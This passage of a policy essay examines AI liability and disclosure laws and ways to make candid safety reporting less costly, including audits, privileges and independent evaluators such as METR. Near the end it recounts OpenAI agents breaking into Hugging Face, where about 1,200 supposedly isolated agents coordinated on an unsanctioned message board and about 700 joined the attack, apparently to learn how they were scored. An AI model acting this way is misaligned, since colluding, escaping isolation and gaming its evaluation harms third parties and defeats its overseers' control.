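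A fine of $1 million is also small for a company with more than $500 million in revenue. In the earlier example of a $100 million harm, looking for the danger and recording it raised the firm's expected cost by $0.85 million. Suppose the firm could avoid this cost by falsely reporting that it had looked and found nothing. A $1 million fine would deter it only if the chance of getting caught was above 85%. The threshold would be about 28% with a $3 million fine, and 8.5% with a $10 million fine, the maximum in an earlier version of California's bill. The example leaves out the scandal and fraud claims that might follow if the firm were caught. But a disaster large enough to fall under these laws could cost far more than $100 million, which would give the firm more reason to lie.

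Developers also face a penalty for failing to follow their own frameworks. This should make published promises more reliable, but it also gives their lawyers a reason to weaken those promises. A developer that promises to run 500 tests before each launch violates its framework if it runs only 400. If it promises only "appropriate testing", the attorney general will have a much harder time proving a violation.

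### What an Illinois auditor will check

The annual audit is the main difference between Illinois's law and the other two. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires that the auditor have access to unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the Act. The auditor and developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. The auditor's report describes and explains any material departure from the rules and recommends improvements. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days.

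The audit could make vague or misleading reports riskier for developers. It covers the Act's whole section on frameworks and reports, including the ban on misleading statements. An auditor who reads the full test results can see whether the published summary leaves out the worst of them. But the Act does not require the auditor to test any models. If the developer never looked for a danger, the auditor may find only that the developer followed a framework that did not require looking for it. The developer also chooses and pays the auditor, so an auditor who wants to be rehired next year has some reason to be lenient.

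Company lawyers try to prevent documents like the audit report, which is an outsider's signed list of the developer's failings. The developer must keep the full version for as long as it offers the model, plus five years, and a plaintiff could request it in discovery. Levi and colleagues suggest that developers run a trial audit before the first compulsory one, to find and fix problems early. A trial audit could improve safety, and its results might also be privileged if lawyers commissioned it.

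### Cruise's incomplete crash report

Cruise, a driverless-taxi company that General Motors controlled, filed a required crash report on time but left out the most important fact, that its car had dragged a pedestrian. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit the pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car struck her and stopped, then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

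Federal rules required Cruise to report the crash to NHTSA, the car-safety regulator, within a day. Cruise described the collision but not the dragging, although many of its employees already knew about it. Cruise also met several agencies on 3 October and tried to play them a video of the crash over a poor connection. Its staff did not mention the dragging. California's motor vehicle department later said it had learned of the dragging from another agency. The department suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars on 24 October.

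In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million and California's utilities regulator $112,500. It also admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report to influence an investigation, and paid a $500,000 criminal fine under a deferred prosecution agreement. The penalties came to about $2.1 million. Losing its permits cost the company far more, because it could no longer run its driverless taxis in California.

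Lawsuits may not have been the main reason for the omission. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate, found that the company's leaders were preoccupied with correcting news reports that blamed their car for the original collision. The firm also criticised the leaders' hostility to regulators, but did not conclude that they had set out to deceive them. Cruise paid for the investigation, and the company later made a more damaging admission to prosecutors. Still, the findings suggest that concern for reputation can distort a compulsory report as much as fear of a lawsuit.

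The car's video of the crash allowed regulators to prove that Cruise's account was incomplete. Readers of an AI developer's three-sentence incident report may have no such record to check it against.

### The shield that Illinois considered

In February 2026, Bill Cunningham, a Democratic state senator, introduced SB 3444 in Illinois. The bill would have freed developers from liability for "critical harms", defined as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage, that a model caused or materially enabled. According to PPC Land (2026), it covered harm from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and from models that did something criminal without meaningful human intervention. To qualify, a developer had to publish a safety protocol and a transparency report before releasing the model, and must not have caused the harm intentionally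 or recklessly.

OpenAI supported the bill. Caitlin Niedermeyer, of the company's policy team, testified that differing state rules could create "friction without meaningfully improving safety" and that state laws should lead towards a federal system. A spokesperson said the bill's approach would reduce the risk of serious harm while letting people and businesses use the technology.

A better argument for a shield than OpenAI's is that developers have a reason to publish less if plaintiffs can use their published test results to prove negligence. Barring negligence claims would remove that reason. However, SB 3444 would have kept liability for recklessness, which usually means going ahead despite a known serious risk. A candid report is good evidence of what the developer knew, so developers would still have had some reason to publish less.

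| What the developer does | Position under negligence law | Position under SB 3444 |
|---|---|---|
| Tests thoroughly, fixes what it finds and reports it | Good defence | Protected |
| Finds a danger, reports it accurately and launches with a partial fix | At risk | Possibly at risk, because the report helps to prove recklessness |
| Tests very little and publishes a thin report | At risk for carelessness | Probably protected, unless the danger was obvious |

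The public would learn most from the second developer's report, but the third developer would be safer from lawsuits. Under negligence law, a plaintiff can at least argue that the third developer should have known about the danger. SB 3444 would have removed that argument, which would have increased the legal advantage of not knowing.

The bill made the shield depend on the existence of a report, which developers could redact and no independent auditor had to check for accuracy. Under the securities rule, by contrast, a company's warnings must be "meaningful", and judges have withheld protection from companies whose warnings were not. According to PPC Land, developers could also comply with SB 3444 by accepting the EU's safety requirements for general-purpose models or by giving a federal agency access to their models. Either route would have brought some outside scrutiny, but both were optional.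 A developer could also skip a new safety protocol if it did not reasonably foresee that its new model would differ materially from one it had already evaluated.

Anthropic opposed SB 3444. Cesar Fernandez, who handles its relations with state governments, called the bill "a get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". Munis (2026) reports in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* that the company backed SB 3261, another bill that would have required plans for public safety and child protection and made developers liable for certain injuries to children. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Munis that the law on highly dangerous activities typically ignores the defendant's state of mind, so SB 3444 set "the bar very low". Gabriel Weil of Touro University objected that developers would get almost complete protection from claims over extreme events in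 return for very little.

The campaign group Secure AI said that 90% of the Illinois residents it polled opposed exempting AI companies from liability. As the group's policy director described it, the poll question left out the reports that developers would have had to publish in return for the exemption.

By mid-April OpenAI had shifted its emphasis, telling Politico that it wanted a consistent framework with penalties similar to those in California and New York. But SB 3444, according to Munis, had no way to enforce its requirement for a safety plan. Cunningham said the final version was "highly unlikely" to include sweeping protection for developers. In July Illinois enacted SB 315, which has no such shield, requires audits and preserves victims' existing rights to sue.

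### xAI's challenge to California's training-data law

Developers can also fight a disclosure rule in court. Since 1 January 2026, California's AB 2013 has required developers of generative AI to publish a "high-level summary" of their training data, including its sources, its approximate size, and whether it contains copyrighted material or personal information. xAI, which makes the Grok models, sued to block the law. *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (Sokhansanj, 2026) explains the company's two main arguments.

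xAI first argues that California is taking its trade secrets without paying for them. The strength of this argument depends on how much detail the law requires, which was still unsettled when Sokhansanj wrote in January. OpenAI and Anthropic had already published summaries, and OpenAI's was particularly general. If California accepts such summaries, xAI will find it hard to show that compliance would reveal anything valuable. Requiring more detail would strengthen xAI's case, so the state has a reason to tolerate vague summaries.

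Second, xAI argues that the law violates the First Amendment by forcing the company to speak. American courts usually let governments require businesses to publish information that is "purely factual and non-controversial". xAI wants courts to limit this rule to preventing deceptive advertising, or to speech that proposes a sale. Sokhansanj thinks the company faces significant hurdles, but that a victory could also threaten SB 53, the RAISE Act and disclosure rules in finance, health and the environment.

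Reports on catastrophic risk may be more vulnerable to this argument than lists of training data. The size of a dataset is a fact, but a developer's assessment of whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon is a judgement that experts may dispute. A state could reduce this legal risk by asking only for facts, such as which tests the developer ran and how often the model failed them. Outsiders could also check those facts more easily than an overall assessment of the danger.

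## Ways to make candid explanation less costly

A state can order a developer to publish its test results, but it can't make engineers write frankly or run tests that no rule requires. Their willingness to do either depends partly on how much the firm risks by being candid. Aviation regulators and American hospitals have spent decades trying to reduce that risk, and some of their methods could suit AI developers.

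### Safety reports that stay out of court

In December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Washington and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made a similar mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning other airlines.

The Aviation Safety Reporting System has filled this gap since 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew send it accounts of mistakes and near misses. NASA runs the system because the agency has no power to punish the people who report. Its staff remove identifying details before they add a report to a public database. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can punish pilots, may not use the reports to do so unless they concern an accident or a crime. If the FAA learns of an unintentional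 violation another way, a pilot who sent NASA a report within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension.

People have filed more than two million reports with NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, so they evidently trust it. Nobody can say how many crashes it has prevented, because flying has become safer for many other reasons too. NASA also warns that voluntary reports do not show how common a problem is.

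An AI engineer could send a similar body an account of the 4 dangerous answers in 200 conversations. But the aviation system mainly protects individuals from their regulator, while the engineer's employer worries about lawsuits from injured customers. Anonymity would also be harder to preserve, because the United States has hundreds of thousands of pilots but only a handful of leading AI developers, so readers might guess which company a report described.

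Under a 2005 federal law, a hospital can send its analysis of an error to an approved patient safety organisation, which compares reports from many hospitals. With narrow exceptions, a plaintiff can't obtain the analysis or use it in court. This privilege does not cover the patient's medical record or material that the hospital keeps for other purposes. In 2017 Florida's Supreme Court held that it also did not cover incident reports that state law required hospitals to create.

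A similar privilege for AI would cover the engineer's analysis of why the model gave dangerous advice, but the family could still demand the conversation itself. If courts followed the Florida ruling, the family could also demand any reports a state required, such as those under California's law on catastrophic risk.

The evidence that the hospital privilege improves safety is thin. In 2019 the inspector general of the US health department found that 59% of general hospitals worked with a patient safety organisation, and 80% of those thought its feedback had helped prevent further harm. The survey recorded only the hospitals' own opinions and could not show what they would have done without the privilege.

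### What injured people would lose

In the earlier example of a $100 million harm, if records had no effect in court, investigating was cheaper than not looking ($0.55 million against $0.6 million). A privilege would create that situation, but it would also reduce what some injured people could expect to receive.

| | Firm does not look | Firm looks, and plaintiffs can use the record | Firm looks, and the record stays out of court |
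|---|---|---|---|
| Expected harm | $2m | $1.5m | $1.5m |
| Firm's expected cost | $0.6m | $1.45m | $0.55m |
| Expected payment to injured people | $0.6m | $1.35m | $0.45m |
| Average payment if the harm happens | $30m | $90m | $30m |

If the firm would not otherwise have investigated, the privilege takes nothing from injured people, because they would have had no record to use. Fewer people would also get hurt. But some firms would have investigated anyway, because a regulator insisted or they wanted a better product. People injured by those firms would lose two-thirds of their expected payment. They would also lose an explanation. The parents in the epilepsy case might obtain their daughter's conversation but never learn that the company had seen the same dangerous advice in its tests.

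The investigation and fix cost $0.1 million, and the firm gains so little from looking that it would stop if they cost more than $0.15 million. The privilege removes a penalty but gives the firm little reason to investigate. Pilots have a stronger reason to report, since a report can save them from a suspension.

A company could also abuse a privilege that covered too much by sending every awkward finding to the safety organisation, much as Google's staff allegedly copied lawyers into ordinary business messages. A narrower privilege might cover only analyses that weigh safety against cost, for which Viscusi's mock jurors punished companies most heavily. Kierans and colleagues want the main American standard for AI risk management to require companies to document such trade-offs and their reasons. Without some protection, a company that did this would be writing the kind of document that hurt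 Ford and GM in court.

Legislators could also compensate injured people for the evidence they lose. The American vaccine programme uses a tax on vaccines to pay people with certain injuries, who do not have to prove that anyone was careless. With a similar fund for AI, the missing evidence would matter less to a family's finances, though the family still wouldn't learn what the company knew.

### Admitting a mistake and paying for it

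In 2001 the University of Michigan's hospitals began to change how they respond when patients are injured. The hospital investigates and tells the patient what it found. If the care was unreasonable, it apologises and offers compensation, and if it thinks the care was reasonable, it explains why and defends its staff. A frank explanation of unreasonable care therefore comes with an offer that may make a lawsuit unnecessary.

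In a 2010 study in the *Annals of Internal Medicine*, Kachalia, Kaufman and colleagues examined 1,131 claims from 1995 to 2007. After the hospitals had fully adopted the programme, the monthly rate of new claims fell from 7.03 to 4.52 per 100,000 patient visits and stays, and the rate of lawsuits fell by about 65%, from 2.13 to 0.75. The typical claim took just under a year to resolve, down from 1.36 years, and total liability costs fell by about 59%.

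These results contradict the belief that admitting mistakes brings many more claims. But the study had no comparison group, and malpractice claims were falling elsewhere in Michigan during the later years. The hospitals also insured themselves and employed their own doctors, so one organisation could decide to admit a mistake and pay for it. Payments to patients fell about as much as total costs did, possibly because patients suffered fewer injuries or because they accepted less money than a lawyer would have won for them.

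A later study by Kachalia and colleagues (2018) compared four Massachusetts hospitals with similar hospitals that had no such programme. They reported that new claims and defence costs improved at some of the four and that liability did not get worse at any of them. The result is more modest than Michigan's, but it rests on a better comparison.

Many states have tried keeping doctors' apologies out of court without requiring anyone to pay. McMichael, Van Horn and Viscusi tested these laws in *"Sorry" Is Never Enough* (2019), when 39 states had one, using eight years of data from a national insurer that covered 90% of American doctors in one specialty. The laws increased both the chance of a lawsuit and the average payment for doctors who did not regularly perform surgery, but made little difference for surgeons.

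Surgical patients often know that something has gone wrong, but a patient whose doctor misread a test may have no idea until the doctor apologises. Even if a law bars the apology from court, she can then look for other evidence. Most apology laws also protect only expressions of sympathy, so "I'm sorry this happened" stays out of court while "I gave you the wrong dose" does not. A careful doctor would therefore express sympathy without explaining the error.

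Chatbot users are much like the patient with the misread test. Someone who has a seizure after following a chatbot's bad schedule may blame her epilepsy. If the company found the conversation and apologised, it could create a claim that would not otherwise exist. An apology law would give the company little reason to apologise. Michigan's approach would at least give it a chance to settle early, without years of legal fees.

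An AI company would still find it harder than a hospital to copy Michigan. A hospital knows who its patients are and usually sees them again. A chatbot company would have to search private conversations for signs of injury, and many users would object. A hospital's admission also normally concerns one patient, while an AI company's admission that its model gave dangerous advice about epilepsy drugs could support claims from thousands of people. The method might work better for a clinic that uses an AI agent, because the clinic can identify the woman whose reminders the agent halved, give her the log and offer to pay for her treatment. She would get a real explanation, but the public might learn nothing if the settlement were confidential.

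### Lower liability for systems that are easier to explain

*Legal Liability for Unavoidable AI Harm Should Depend on Explainability* (2025), a public policy conference talk listed by Lingnan University in Hong Kong, proposes rewarding explanation directly. It uses game theory, the mathematical study of how people respond to each other's choices, and starts from the premise that some AI failures are unavoidable. Examples include hallucination, in which a model makes things up, and specification gaming, in which a system meets the literal terms of its goal in a way its designers didn't want.

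The proposal would reduce developers' liability as they demonstrated more explainability. Courts would use benchmarks to judge whether a harm was unavoidable or came from a design flaw, and industry would lead standard-setting so that the standards kept up with the technology. The poster *Optimal AI Liability for Unavoidable Risks* presents the same model. The proposal is theoretical, and no legislature or court appears to have adopted it.

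Reducing a developer's liability as its explainability score rises assumes that a benchmark can measure explainability and that a higher score means a better understanding of the system. Suppose harms from a developer's product would cost it $10 million a year under full liability, and each point on a 100-point explainability scale cuts its liability by 0.5% of that amount. Raising its score from 40 to 80 would reduce what it pays from $8 million to $6 million a year. It could do this by building better explanations for $3 million, or by tuning its existing ones to the benchmark for $0.5 million. Only the tuning would pay for itself within a year, but it would give outsiders no new information.

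The discount can also weaken the incentive to prevent harm. Suppose a safety fix costs $700,000 and would prevent $1 million of harm. At a score of 40, the fix would save the developer $800,000 in liability, so it is worth making. At a score of 80, it would save only $600,000, so the developer doesn't make it.

The fairwashing experiments and the conflicting tests of faithfulness give reason to worry that developers could tune their explanations to a benchmark. If developers help write the benchmark, they can favour a test that their own explanations pass. *False Sense of Security in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024) predicted that companies seeking to limit their legal risk would spend heavily on explainable models even if these were no safer or more accurate. That prediction partly concerned the abandoned European AI Liability Directive, but the incentive would be the same.

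*A risk-based approach to assessing liability risk for AI-driven harms* (2024) argues that a system's explanations are too unreliable to determine who is liable. It would hold the provider responsible when a system gives inconsistent explanations, while a user who misread a sound explanation might share the blame. Under that rule, explanations could still create liability for the provider, but producing them would not entitle it to reduced liability.

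A better test would use cases that the developer had not seen. An examiner could change the area rating on thousands of loan applications, as in the earlier example, and check whether the lender's explanations mentioned the neighbourhood whenever it changed the result. The lender could still prepare for this, but the easiest way to pass might be to give honest explanations.

Kierans and colleagues suggest tying legal relief to a company's safety practices. Their model is the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which caps what the American nuclear industry must pay for an accident. They propose that a federal body certify AI developers' documentation, and they think a similar cap could persuade companies to take part. An inspector can judge whether records are complete more easily than whether an explanation is faithful. But Kierans and colleagues acknowledge that a large enough nuclear disaster would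 cause more harm than the cap covers, leaving victims partly uncompensated.

### Accounts that outsiders write

A firm has less opportunity to word a report defensively if someone else writes it. Anthropic's arrangement with METR is the most developed example in AI. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 15 October 2026) announced that the company had started to give a METR team access similar to an employee's. The update said that some safety information could help malicious people or was commercially sensitive, so outsiders would study it and publish their evidence and conclusions.

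According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the six METR employees had company equipment and desks and could use the same kinds of internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic cannot veto their findings. It can require redactions within categories agreed in advance, but the company decides whether a passage falls into one of them.

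The terms looked broader in the study of research speed that METR published three weeks later. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR could disclose whether a finding depended on the redacted material. METR also included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, though some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the information they protected. Readers could therefore see where the gaps were, which they usually can't in a company's own report.

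Redactions had mattered much less earlier in the year. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined the danger that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might act against their developers' wishes. METR stated that, apart from those noted in the report, the companies had made no redactions important to its conclusions. The heavier redactions in November concerned the pace of research, which is more useful to rivals, so the difference is consistent with Anthropic's commercial explanation.

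Outside review can also change what a firm says. METR criticised the evidence in Anthropic's February report, then published an updated review in which it anticipated changes to the public version. Readers could compare the two reviews, but they can't do this with most drafts that a company's lawyers have edited.

An outside evaluator's report may be harder for a plaintiff to use than a memo by one of the company's own engineers, because the report may count as hearsay. The plaintiff might still use it to show that someone had warned the company of the danger. A company that invites evaluators is therefore less protected than one that never looks for dangers, and a cautious lawyer could advise against inviting them.

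### Who controls the evaluator

Critics doubt that METR is independent enough. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic could not take away. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of those people. Gyges thinks the independence rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR.

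Staffing is a fair concern. Bot Mutiny reports that the November study took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff and involved some fifteen interviews. METR took no money from Anthropic for the study, only free use of Anthropic's models. But METR also published criticism that Anthropic would probably have preferred to avoid, which a captured evaluator would have been unlikely to do. The criticism included METR's view that Anthropic's early-warning threshold may already have been crossed.

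Other evaluators depend on the developer for money. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that Anthropic and Accenture, a consulting firm, each expected to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. Anthropic acknowledged that there were no standards for what such evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them. According to Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026), Anthropic will pay Accenture but thinks pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic has promised a proposal by 15 December on how governments could support evaluators' funding, access and independence.

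Developers may also want more control than these announcements suggest. Two days before Anthropic described its terms with METR, *OpenAI e Anthropic querem controlar relatórios de segurança da IA* (Antonelli, 2026) reported that both companies wanted to control safety reports. Evaluators warned that this threatened their independence, and limits on access and cuts to reports were already affecting their work. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) described similar doubts about evaluators' independence and about the science of evaluation.

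Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that trusted evaluators can't replace public evidence. An accountant checks a company's books against settled rules, but no settled method exists for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. If evaluators see the evidence and publish only their judgement, other researchers can't find their mistakes or develop better standards. On this view, METR's table of missing evidence helps readers decide how far to trust the study but does little to help researchers repeat it.

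A legislature could require outside evaluations instead of letting developers decide whether to invite an evaluator. Illinois will require annual audits from 2028. A proposal in the Massachusetts Senate would make large developers hire independent evaluators to assess catastrophic risks every four months, according to The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*. Under both measures, developers would still hire their own auditors or evaluators.

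### Two accounts of the Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and the reports on the break-in offer a rare chance to compare a firm's account with an outsider's. METR investigated the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration. It found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be mainly trying to learn how OpenAI was scoring them. OpenAI's report also covered the company's conduct, including the warning signs it had missed.

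For a negligence claim, OpenAI's disclosure of the missed warnings was more damaging than METR's findings. METR's work helps explain why the agents attacked, but a court would also ask whether a careful company would have stopped them. The missed warnings bear directly on that question. They came weeks before the attack, outside the period that OpenAI had asked METR to examine.

OpenAI could choose which of its failures to admit, while METR could not investigate failures outside its assignment, so OpenAI was not necessarily more candid. An evaluator who can publish freely may still miss the most important facts if the firm decides which period the evaluation covers. The agreement should therefore let the evaluator extend that period when the evidence suggests a problem began earlier.

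### Matching the design to the cause

| Why a firm might give a protective explanation | Design that addresses it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A frank record would prove what the firm knew | Protected reporting | Injured people lose evidence |
| Admitting a mistake would invite a claim | Disclosure with compensation | The firm must know whom it hurt |
| The firm can choose among several accurate explanations | Lower liability for systems that pass outside tests | Firms may tune their explanations to the test |
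| The firm decides what its report covers | Accounts by independent evaluators | The firm may limit access, dates or publication |

None of these designs does much to protect trade secrets, since a rival can learn as much from a protected report that leaks as from an ordinary one. They also do little about firms that never look for dangers. To address that problem, Arlen and Kraakman proposed making every firm pay something but charging less to those that investigate and report.

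In the $100 million example, a legislature could let plaintiffs use a firm's records to obtain compensation but not punitive damages. It could also give a firm that skipped a standard test the same 60% chance of being held liable as a firm whose records proved it knew of the danger. Skipping the test would then cost the firm $1.2 million, while running it would cost $1 million. Injured people could expect $0.9 million from a firm that ran the test, twice what they would receive if its records stayed out of court. The hard part would be deciding which tests are standard, because if a court chose too few, firms could ignore the rest.
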